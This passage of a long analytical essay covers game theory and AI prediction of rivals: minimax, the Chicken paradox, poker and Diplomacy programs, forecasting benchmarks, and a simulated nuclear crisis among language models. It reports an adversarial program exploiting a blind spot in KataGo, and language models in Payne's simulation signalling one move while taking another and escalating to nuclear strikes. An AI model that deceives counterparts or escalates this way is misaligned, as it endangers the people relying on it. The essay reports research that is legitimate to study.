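A government can have one of these abilities without the others. A forecaster might correctly expect a rival to attack in one year out of ten and have no idea which year. A spy might copy the invasion orders without understanding the reasons for them, and so be no help once the rival changes its mind.

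### Two mountain passes

Suppose an attacker can send its army through one of two mountain passes, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The north pass leads to a city worth 3 to the attacker, and the south pass leads to a town worth 1. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's choice | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Goes north | 0 | 3 |
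| Goes south | 1 | 0 |

Williams (1954) solves the same problem for two military installations in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND Corporation primer on game theory. An attacker that always goes north because the city is worth more will find the north pass guarded and gain nothing. It does better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several moves with fixed probabilities.

Let *p* be the chance that the attacker goes north and *q* the chance that the defender guards north. The attacker's average gain is 3*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. If *p* is a quarter, this becomes ¾(1 − *q*) + ¾*q*, which is ¾ whatever *q* is. An attacker who goes north a quarter of the time therefore gains ¾ on average against any defender, however intelligent.

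The defender's best reply is to guard north three quarters of the time, which prevents the attacker from averaging more than ¾.

A correct forecast doesn't improve on this. The defender may know that the attack will come this month, and so when to call up its troops, and that there is a 25% chance it will come in the north. But at those odds the defender loses ¾ on average whichever pass it guards.

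A model of the attacker helps the defender only if the attacker has a habit. Suppose the attacker goes north a quarter of the time overall, but never twice in a row. After an attack in the north, the defender can safely guard the south. After an attack in the south, the attacker goes north a third of the time, and the defender does best to guard the north. This lowers the attacker's average payoff to ½.

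Spying can do more. A defender who reads the attacker's actual orders loses nothing, and even a spy who names the right pass only 80% of the time cuts the attacker's average to 0.3.

| What the defender has | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.75 |
| A correct forecast of the odds | 0.75 |
| A model of the attacker's habit | 0.5 |
| A secret spy who is right 80% of the time | 0.3 |
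| The attacker's actual orders | 0 |

As Williams explains, the attacker can let the defender know its odds and all its past choices, as long as it hides the next choice. The safest way to hide that choice is to make it at random at the last moment. If the attacker draws one of four cards on the morning of the attack, even a perfect mind-reader couldn't learn the choice the night before, because the attacker wouldn't know it yet.

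### The minimax theorem

If neither side randomizes, the attacker can guarantee a gain of only 0, while the defender can limit its loss only to 1, by always guarding the north. Mixed strategies close that gap because the attacker can then guarantee an average gain of ¾, and the defender can hold its average loss to the same amount.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, covers any game in which two sides have directly opposed interests and a finite list of moves. Every such game has a value, meaning that one side has a mixed strategy that secures at least that much on average, and the other has one that concedes no more on average. In symbols, max min *A*(*p*, *q*) = min max *A*(*p*, *q*), where one side chooses *p* to maximize its average gain *A* and the other chooses *q* to minimize it.

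This made game theory attractive to military planners. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls that a commander with such a strategy could announce it in advance and lose nothing. But RAND's enthusiasm soon faded. Realistic military games were too complicated to solve, and most weren't pure conflicts, since both sides can lose disastrously in a nuclear war.

Computers have since made much larger games solvable, but the second problem remains. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) likewise describes pure conflict as appropriate for chess or poker but not typical of markets and diplomacy. The United States and China compete over AI, yet both would suffer if an AI caused a catastrophe.

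The theorem also covers only two sides. With three, any two can combine against the third, and a strategy that is safe against each rival separately may not be safe against both together.

Both sides must also know all the possible moves. If the defender worked out how to block both passes with landslides, the attacker would lose its ¾ without the defender having predicted its choice. An AI that is better at inventing moves could therefore beat a rival whose choices it can't foresee.

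Finally, the guarantee is an average, so it is most useful to a side that can survive some bad luck. Williams warns that a player who could be ruined by one result shouldn't treat that result as equal to many small losses. Once the payoffs account for ruin, one side's loss usually no longer equals the other's gain.

### Why real rivals have habits

Choosing by chance feels irresponsible, especially when the decision is important. Williams replies that all the careful thought goes into setting the odds, and that the chance device is "an instrument of your will and not your master". A general who lost a city after choosing this way would find that argument hard to make.

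American military practice suggests that the argument didn't persuade many commanders. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) compared army doctrine with von Neumann's theory and found that mixed strategies presented "more difficulties" than the rest of the theory, though they might suit small units. Almost fifty years later, *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003) found that the army's decision process had hardly changed and still had no set method for choosing a course of action.

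People are also bad at being random. Psychologists have often found that people trying to make up a random sequence switch between the options too much, like the attacker who never went north twice in a row.

Even a rival that can randomize perfectly needs the right odds, which depend on what each result is worth to each side. An attacker who wrongly thought the two passes equally valuable would toss a coin to choose between them. The defender could then guard the north every time and hold the attacker to an average payoff of ½.

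Large operations are even harder to randomize. An attacker that has to spend months building roads and supply depots near one pass can't wait until the final morning to choose a pass at random.

A good modeller can therefore still gain an advantage, but acting on a model carries its own risk. Suppose the attacker notices that the defender guards each pass half the time. By going north every time, the attacker can average 1½, twice what its safe strategy secures. But this makes the attacker predictable too, and if the defender notices and always guards the north pass, the attacker will gain nothing. The defender might even leave the north pass open for a few weeks as bait.

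Williams rejects the objection that odds make sense only in a repeated game. He says the mathematics was developed for a single play, and that a chance device is the best protection when the enemy has excellent spies and the decision matters greatly. A single decision is also harder to model, because the rival hasn't left a series of similar choices to learn from.

### When a perfect predictor has to give way

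In the example of the two passes, better information never harms the side that has it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel explain in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) that this is true in games of pure conflict but not in all games.

Chicken is the best-known exception. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who gives way loses face. If neither gives way, they crash. The first number in each cell below is the result for a driver who can predict the other perfectly, and the second is the rival's.

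| Predictor's choice | Rival gives way | Rival drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the rival knows about the predictor's ability. If the rival decides to drive on, the predictor foresees it and gives way, losing 1 instead of 10. If the rival decides to give way, the predictor foresees that and drives on. The rival therefore drives on and wins.

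In *Superior Beings*, Brams (1983) used game theory to ask how an ordinary person would fare against an all-knowing opponent. The all-knowing player loses at chicken, a result Brams called the paradox of omniscience. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* explains that this happens because knowing everything doesn't make a player immortal.

The same could happen in a standoff between governments. If the leader's AI correctly predicts that the rival won't back down, the leader still has to choose between retreat and war. A rival that knows the leader trusts the AI also has a reason to become truly unwilling to back down, since a bluff wouldn't fool the AI.

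Brams finds in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that the paradox occurs in only six of the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four results from best to worst. In these six, which include Chicken, a known ability to predict gives the opponent its best result at the predictor's expense. Brams argues elsewhere that Chicken isn't the best model of the Cuban missile crisis, though people often use it for that.

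### Ways out of the paradox

Real predictors make mistakes, and a mistake in Chicken can be fatal to the rival as well. Let *a* be the predictor's accuracy, whichever choice the rival makes. If the rival drives on, it wins 1 with probability *a* and crashes with probability 1 − *a*, so its expected payoff is *a* − 10(1 − *a*). If it gives way, its expected payoff is −*a*. Driving on is better only when *a* is above 83%.

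If a crash meant losing 1,000 instead of 10, the predictor would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time before the rival could safely exploit it. Few governments would trust a rival's AI that much in a confrontation that could lead to nuclear war, so the paradox is probably weakest in such high-stakes conflicts.

The predictor could also hide its ability. When neither driver can predict the other, each can settle into a strategy of driving on 10% of the time, for an average result of −0.1. A secret predictor facing such a rival would win 90% of the time and give way the other 10%, for an average of 0.8. Once the rival found out, the predictor's result would fall to −1.

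Secrecy is valuable in pure conflict too. If the attacker at the two passes learned about the spy who is right 80% of the time, it would go north more often, so that the spy's mistakes happened where they hurt the defender most. It could raise its average from 0.3 to 0.43 by going north four times in seven. The spy would still help the defender, but less.

The more often a side uses a secret ability, the more likely the other side is to suspect it. In the Second World War, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane over enemy convoys they had already located by reading coded messages, so that the enemy would blame the plane. An AI company would find it especially hard to hide a general ability to predict, because it makes money by advertising what its models can do. A government could more easily hide a particular system or source.

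The predictor can also avoid this problem by committing first. If it throws its steering wheel out of the window before the rival decides, the rival has to give way. But this requires no foresight, so the rival can do it too, and if both do it at once, they crash. Once committed, the predictor also can't use anything it learns later.

Brams proposed changing the rules so that the drivers can keep responding to each other after their first choices. Both giving way can then become a stable result. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, objects that this doesn't resolve the paradox in the ordinary game, where each side chooses once. Brams's version fits a trade dispute, in which governments can change course many times, while the ordinary game is closer to a missile launch, which a government usually can't call back.

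### When both sides gain from prediction

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a modern form of prediction, in which a side that has an AI agent's source code can run a copy to see what the agent will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, Alice loses her savings and the company takes $150,000. She has no reason to trust the company, so she declines, and neither gains anything.

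The company then shares enough code for Alice to test the AI at a cost of $7,000. In the new equilibrium, she runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI. The company cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, so both benefit from Alice's ability to predict the AI.

If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, but the company would cheat just 1% of the time. Cheaper prediction changes the behaviour of the side being predicted, even when the other side checks no more often. This is a good argument for the inspections that an AI agreement would need, since a government that wants its rival's trust may gain by being easier to predict.

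Kovařík and colleagues found that the effect of prediction depends on the kind of game:

| Situation | Who benefits when one side can predict the other |
|---|---|
| Pure conflict, such as the two passes | The predictor |
| Games where it pays to commit first, such as Chicken | The side it predicts |
| Lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation | Both |
| Cooperation depends on privacy | Neither, and both may lose |

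When prediction takes almost no resources, the predicted side in effect moves first, because it chooses knowing that the predictor will see its choice and respond. This can put the predictor at a disadvantage. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect without AI, in games where moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

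These results assume that the predictor always picks its best reply to what it sees. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely the results apply. A government with a reputation for carrying out threats even when doing so harms its own interests might refuse to back down, even after foreseeing that its rival would not back down either.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

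Forecasting a rival differs from forecasting the weather because a rival that learns of the forecast can change its plans. If a defender announces that an attack will come in the north and sends its troops there, the attacker will go south and the forecast will be wrong. A forecast of an attack in the south would fail in the same way.

The only forecast that gives neither side a reason to change is a 25% chance of an attack in the north, with the defender guarding the north 75% of the time. The forecast still holds if it is made public, because the defender can't use it to choose which pass to guard.

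*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) compares a self-defeating forecast to a time traveller who causes his grandfather's death and so prevents his own birth. It eliminates every outcome that a player would avoid after predicting it. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) calls the remaining outcomes "immune against their anticipation". Both papers assume that everyone is perfectly predictable and would have been even if they had chosen differently, which is far more than any real forecaster can count on.

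Keeping a forecast secret protects it only until someone acts on it. If the defender moves its troops to the north pass, the attacker can see them and infer the forecast.

This also makes forecasts hard to judge. Suppose an AI warns of an attack ten times, and the rival would have attacked in six of those cases. The government strengthens its defences every time, and the rival calls off five of the six attacks. Only one attack follows the ten warnings, so the AI appears to have been right once, although six of its warnings were useful. If its developers then trained it on what happened, it might learn to ignore the signs that had made those warnings useful.

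Forecasts can also make themselves come true, as when a government's mistaken belief in a race helps to start one.

### Planning without a prediction

Under long-standing American military doctrine, commanders try not to rely on guesses about the enemy's intentions. As Haywood describes it, a commander should choose the most promising course given what the enemy can do. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* explains that the commander tests each possible course against each thing the enemy could do.

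At the two passes, a defender who plans for the worst case guards the north and never loses more than 1. Guarding the south instead relies on a prediction of what the attacker intends. If *b* is the probability the defender assigns to an attack in the south, it expects to lose 3(1 − *b*) by guarding the south and *b* by guarding the north. It should therefore guard the south only if it is more than 75% sure the attack will come there.

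A fast response can replace a prediction. Suppose the defender builds a road along the ridge, so that one force can wait in the middle and reach the right pass in time for four attacks out of five. The force sets out only after the attack begins, so it doesn't have to predict anything. The road helps the defender exactly as much as the spy who is right 80% of the time, because both leave the attacker with a one-in-five chance of getting through whichever pass it picks.

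Knowing a rival's plan is also useless to a side that can't respond. A defender who reads the attacker's orders but has no troops within a day's march of the city will still lose it. The historian Ralph Bennett, writing about intelligence in the Second World War, calls it "a grave error" to assume that a side can thwart the other's intentions just by discovering them.

Some of the strongest claims about superior AI rest on planning more than on prediction. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of such AI, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win.

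Stockfish does not need to predict its opponent's exact moves. It searches through the possible replies and looks for moves that hold up against the best of them. A rival of a much more capable AI might likewise foresee that it would lose without knowing how.

But the comparison depends on the rules of chess. Both players can see the whole board, they start with equal forces, and the weaker player has many chances to make a mistake. Stockfish would lose to a beginner if enough of its pieces were removed. At the two passes, the defender can't see the attacker's choice, and an attacker who randomises properly averages at least ¾, however skilled the defender is.

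Similarly, Brams found that in many other games a superior being does no better than an ordinary player would in its place. A weaker side that understands this has good reason to avoid contests like chess and seek ones with hidden choices, few moves and little room for skill.

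## How well AI systems have predicted and out-planned opponents

Researchers have tested AI at two games that, unlike chess, involve secrecy: poker, in which players hide their cards, and Diplomacy, a board game in which players make secret deals and break them. More recently, they have tested AI in simulated crises and on real events.

### Poker and Diplomacy

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four leading professionals. It won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), a margin far too large to be luck.

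Libratus needed almost no opponent modelling. It had played a simplified version of poker against itself a huge number of times, gradually favouring the moves that would have done better. This brought it close to a Nash equilibrium, so by the minimax theorem no opponent could win much from it on average, and it profited from the professionals' mistakes without having to foresee them. Each night it also repaired gaps in its own play by working out replies to the bet sizes that the professionals used most and the simplified version lacked, but this did not involve predicting anyone's next move.

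Self-play works less well in games with more players, where a player can need allies and so has to know how the others play. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a program for Diplomacy purely by self-play. It was better than any human at a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game it learned a style of play incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, used the board and its conversations to predict what each of the other players would do. It then chose its own move and wrote messages to support it. In 40 online games against 82 people, it averaged 25.8% of the available points, more than twice the human average. Its opponents didn't know that they were playing a machine, so they had no reason to look for its habits. The score also reflects Cicero's negotiation and tactics as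 well as its predictions.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against KataGo repeatedly. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it.

The attacking program lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The program won this way without out-planning KataGo in the usual sense. The trick was simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

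The same research group later tested three defences. One trained KataGo on examples of the trick, another trained it over repeated rounds against new attackers, and the third used a different kind of neural network. In 2024 the group reported that some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

A program can therefore beat every ordinary opponent and still have a weakness that a much weaker program can exploit. But the attacker has to find that weakness first, and here it played a vast number of practice games against its target to do so. A rival that couldn't practise against the leader's AI would find it much harder to discover such a weakness.

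### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Libratus, Cicero and KataGo could each play only one game. Language models can play any game described to them in words, including games with dozens of possible moves and no known best strategy.

Early results on opponent modelling were poor. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts and couldn't take proper account of differences between opponents.

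Kenneth Payne of King's College London then built a longer test, in which each model had to write down its forecast of the rival's move before choosing its own. The players were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a much larger army. Seven scenarios gave them different reasons to fight, such as a test of an alliance, a race for minerals or a threat to overthrow the government.

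Each turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection:** the model assessed the situation, the rival's honesty and its own ability to predict.
2. **Forecast:** it named the move it expected from the rival and how confident it was.
3. **Decision:** it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different.

Both sides acted at the same time. They picked from 30 moves, which Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the moves but not the scores. Whichever side chose the more aggressive move gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

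### How accurate the forecasts were

Payne measured how many points each forecast was from the rival's actual move. The wins below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Wins out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 4 |

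Claude predicted best. Its errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low, and averaged 6 points too high. GPT-5.2 underestimated how harshly rivals would act by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Payne's appendix reports these averages for all 21 games, but the main text gives the same figures for games without a deadline.

The scale makes these forecasts hard to judge. An exchange of artillery fire scores 60 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that predicted an artillery exchange when the rival chose all-out war was "within 50 points". Near the top of the scale, a forecast that was off by one step could miss by 100 points. The models also never used any of the eight moves that made concessions, which left fewer possibilities to predict. It would be useful to compare the forecasts with a simple rule that predicts the rival will repeat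 its last move.

### Whether prediction led to winning

The more accurate models won more often, but with only three models, the rankings for accuracy and wins would match by chance one time in six. The results also changed completely when a scenario set a deadline.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
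| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 made fairly good forecasts but lost every time. It often detected that a rival was exploiting its restraint but held back again. With a deadline, the average score of its moves rose from 78 to 200, and it won three quarters of its games. Because the rules gave territory to the more aggressive side, its greater escalation probably explains this reversal better than any change in its forecasts.

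One game shows why an average error can mislead. On turn 11 of 12, Claude was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats before without following through, and Claude read this as weakness, but also wrote that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, which scores 850, and won.

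That 600-point miss would add only about 55 points to Claude's average error over 11 turns, but it came on the turn that decided the game. Gemini made the same kind of mistake twice, citing GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked. The models had described their rival's habit correctly, but they predicted it would continue even after the deadline had given the rival a reason to change.

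### How often deception worked

The models' signals often differed from their actions. GPT-5.2's matched 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. These figures don't measure how often a rival was fooled. Each player saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal couldn't mislead a rival about that turn's move and could only affect the sender's reputation on later turns.

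Claude used its reputation most effectively. When its action scored below 200, it matched its signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, it went further than its signal 70% of the time. Its rivals had a record of recent turns that showed this pattern, but Payne found that they failed to adapt to it.

GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise came after an accurate signal. In one game against Gemini, it announced a serious escalation on turn 18 and then did much less. On turn 19, it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose that action, but Gemini had expected conventional war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose.

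Rivals made a milder move after only 27% of the 285 open threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). After a model used nuclear weapons, the rival backed down in 4 of 28 cases.

### Objections to the simulation

Payne built random escalation into the rules. Whenever a model chose a nuclear move, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. The game reported the accident only to the model that had moved. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war.

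Payne defends the accidents by arguing that real crises also involve faulty equipment, garbled messages and officers who exceed their orders. The paper also reports the models' choices before each accident, and in the two nuclear wars that began by accident, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a move at least 600 points above Gemini's forecast. Gemini would therefore have been badly wrong even without the accidents, though they made the outcome worse.

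The Cold War setting may also have influenced how the models behaved. Payne answers that some historical background is useful, that each model played both countries, and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. Those differences are good evidence that the setting didn't dictate one style of play, but it could still have made all three more aggressive. Some scenarios openly encouraged aggression. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

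The models were also old by the end of 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4 dating from May 2025. Payne accepts that newer models may behave differently, but he found similar styles of play in an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. That study covered 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperated even when rivals exploited them, and Anthropic's were flexible. Some habits may therefore last from one generation to the next, but GPT-5.2's behavior changed under a deadline, so predictions based on those habits could be wrong.

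No people played, so the results don't measure how well a model can predict a human leader. Payne replies that simulations can be useful once researchers have checked them against how people reason, and that some of the models' mistakes resemble human ones. GPT-5.2's optimism about its rivals, for example, resembles the way governments misjudged each other before the First World War. Such similarities are a reason to compare the models with people, but they can't replace that comparison.

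Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, some of which threatened the player's survival, so the stakes may account for part of the deadlines' apparent effect.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test AI against people on real-world events. A fair test needs events that haven't happened yet, because a model's training data may cover past ones. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't reliably work, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026).

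ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. Some of its questions come from data series, including one on armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people forecast events such as elections and wars.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

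*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a test of forecasting accuracy, found that expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The institute then projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

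In July 2026, about four months earlier than expected, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

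Cassi's system also ranked above the typical superforecaster on market questions, which depend more on judgement about unusual events. In the spring, superforecasters were still ahead on those questions, scoring 0.039 to the best AI's 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

ForecastBench also converts its results to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings around September:

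| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language model without special tuning | Just over 61 |

A forecaster who gave each of a series of events a 68.9% chance would score 68.9 if they all happened. Harford points out that even the best forecasters are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

### How solid the tie with superforecasters is

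The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to comparing improving AI with a fixed human score. The company has a commercial reason to object, but the criticism is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

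AI systems can also do well on market questions by copying the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August reliably beat the market price it had been given, and neither did the superforecasters. A government trying to predict a rival's secret decision will often have no such price to start from.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the frozen baseline in its FutureEval tournaments. AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions, and the AI systems had an hour and a half. The topics included elections, geopolitics, business and technology, and the outcomes were known by May.

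The score compares how much probability a team of the ten best AI systems and a team of the professionals gave to what happened. It is 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability), averaged over the questions, so 0 is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores since 2024. The last column converts each score into the probability the AI team would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

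| Season | AI team's score | Equivalent AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals were still slightly ahead in the summer, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. The spring result in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) had a 95% range of −4.9 to 2.4, which excludes a gap as large as those of early 2025. The best individuals remain ahead, but fewer professionals now beat every AI system, with four of the ten doing so in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

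AI has done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won it for the first time in September. Finishing first among many entrants can be partly luck. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, despite working with a company that makes AI forecasters.

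De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Such research could help a government follow a rival's public actions, but it is less useful when the important documents are secret.

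Together, these tests show that the best AI systems match top human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months. They are much weaker evidence about longer-term forecasts. For instance, Cassi's leading entry dates from 10 May, so the July announcement could be based on only about two months of outcomes.

They also mix political questions with many others. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares AI and expert forecasts of political events, but its expert forecasts cover only six events, too few to tell whether AI or experts forecast better.

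### Forecasts of how a rival would respond

A government planning against a rival usually needs a conditional forecast, such as how the rival will act if the government imposes sanctions and how it will act if the government doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

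Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a government sends warships to a disputed island only in tense weeks. The chance of an attack is 5% in a calm week. In a tense week it is 30% with the ships and would be 40% without them. An accurate forecaster would rate an attack six times as likely in weeks when the ships sail. This makes the ships look dangerous, although they prevent a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise happen in tense weeks.

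To choose well, the government needs to know what difference the ships make. It can't learn this directly from history, because no one can replay a week with a different decision. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging, though a real rival may have more options and more to hide than a player in the game.

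A forecaster also has to update its forecasts when a rival changes plans. EvolveCast, an earlier study described in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, found that language models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. Claude made a similar error at the end of its game against GPT-5.2, when it saw signs of desperation but still expected restraint.

Forecasts of AI itself have been unusually poor. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. A competitor that relied on these forecasts would tend to expect its rivals' breakthroughs later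 than they happened.

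## Whether a leading AI could anticipate a real government or company

The best AI systems now match top human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months. A government in a race wants something harder, which is to know what a few people will do when they are trying to keep it secret. The argument that a leading AI could provide this depends on four claims:

1. The leader can learn the facts that settle a rival's choice.
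2. Its AI can work out the choice from those facts.
3. The rival doesn't hide, bluff or adapt enough to spoil the prediction.
4. The warning comes in time, and the people in charge believe it and act on it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that a government can succeed at some of these and fail at others. The CIA learned a great deal about Vladimir Putin's plans, but the Taipei Times (2026) reports that it never determined for certain when he decided on a full invasion. Some of its analysts later concluded that he most likely decided in the first half of 2020. Washington warned its allies, but several doubted the warning. France's military chief admitted in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia.

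### Missing facts and planted ones

A strategic surprise is a major move by a rival that a government failed to foresee or prepare for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025), Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but won't eliminate such surprises. He thinks the necessary data will often be unavailable. Secretive states such as North Korea are hard to spy on, and legal limits and classification rules block access to some of the data that agencies do have.

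Brenner's *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) gives the example of Cuba in 1962. The United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything similar. An AI trained on past Soviet behaviour would tend to make the same mistake. But a good one might also have pointed out how much the conclusion depended on the lack of photographs, which would have been a strong argument for another flight.

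Rivals also plant false evidence. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer quoted in Bajak's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024), compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone else is "constantly trying to steal your pieces" and adding pieces from a different puzzle.

A rival can make a warning sign less informative by faking it often, even if the fakes convince no one. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 10%, and tanks move to the border before 90% of attacks but in only 10% of ordinary months. Seeing the tanks raises the chance of an attack to 50%. If the rival starts holding exercises, so that tanks move in half of all ordinary months, seeing them raises the chance only to 17%. A more intelligent AI can't learn more from that sign, though it could look for others that are harder to fake. Egypt did something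 similar in 1973, when it repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal before attacking that October.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that AI could get round secrecy altogether. They distinguish technological secrets, such as how a weapon works, from "social secrets", such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. They suggest that, in an extreme case, AI might work out roughly what was said in a private discussion that nobody had spied on or leaked.

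A leading AI could more plausibly anticipate a government's or company's routine decisions than a decision to go to war. Statistical methods work best when they have many similar choices to learn from, and a head of government decides whether to invade a neighbour a few times at most.

### Whether some choices are too chaotic to predict

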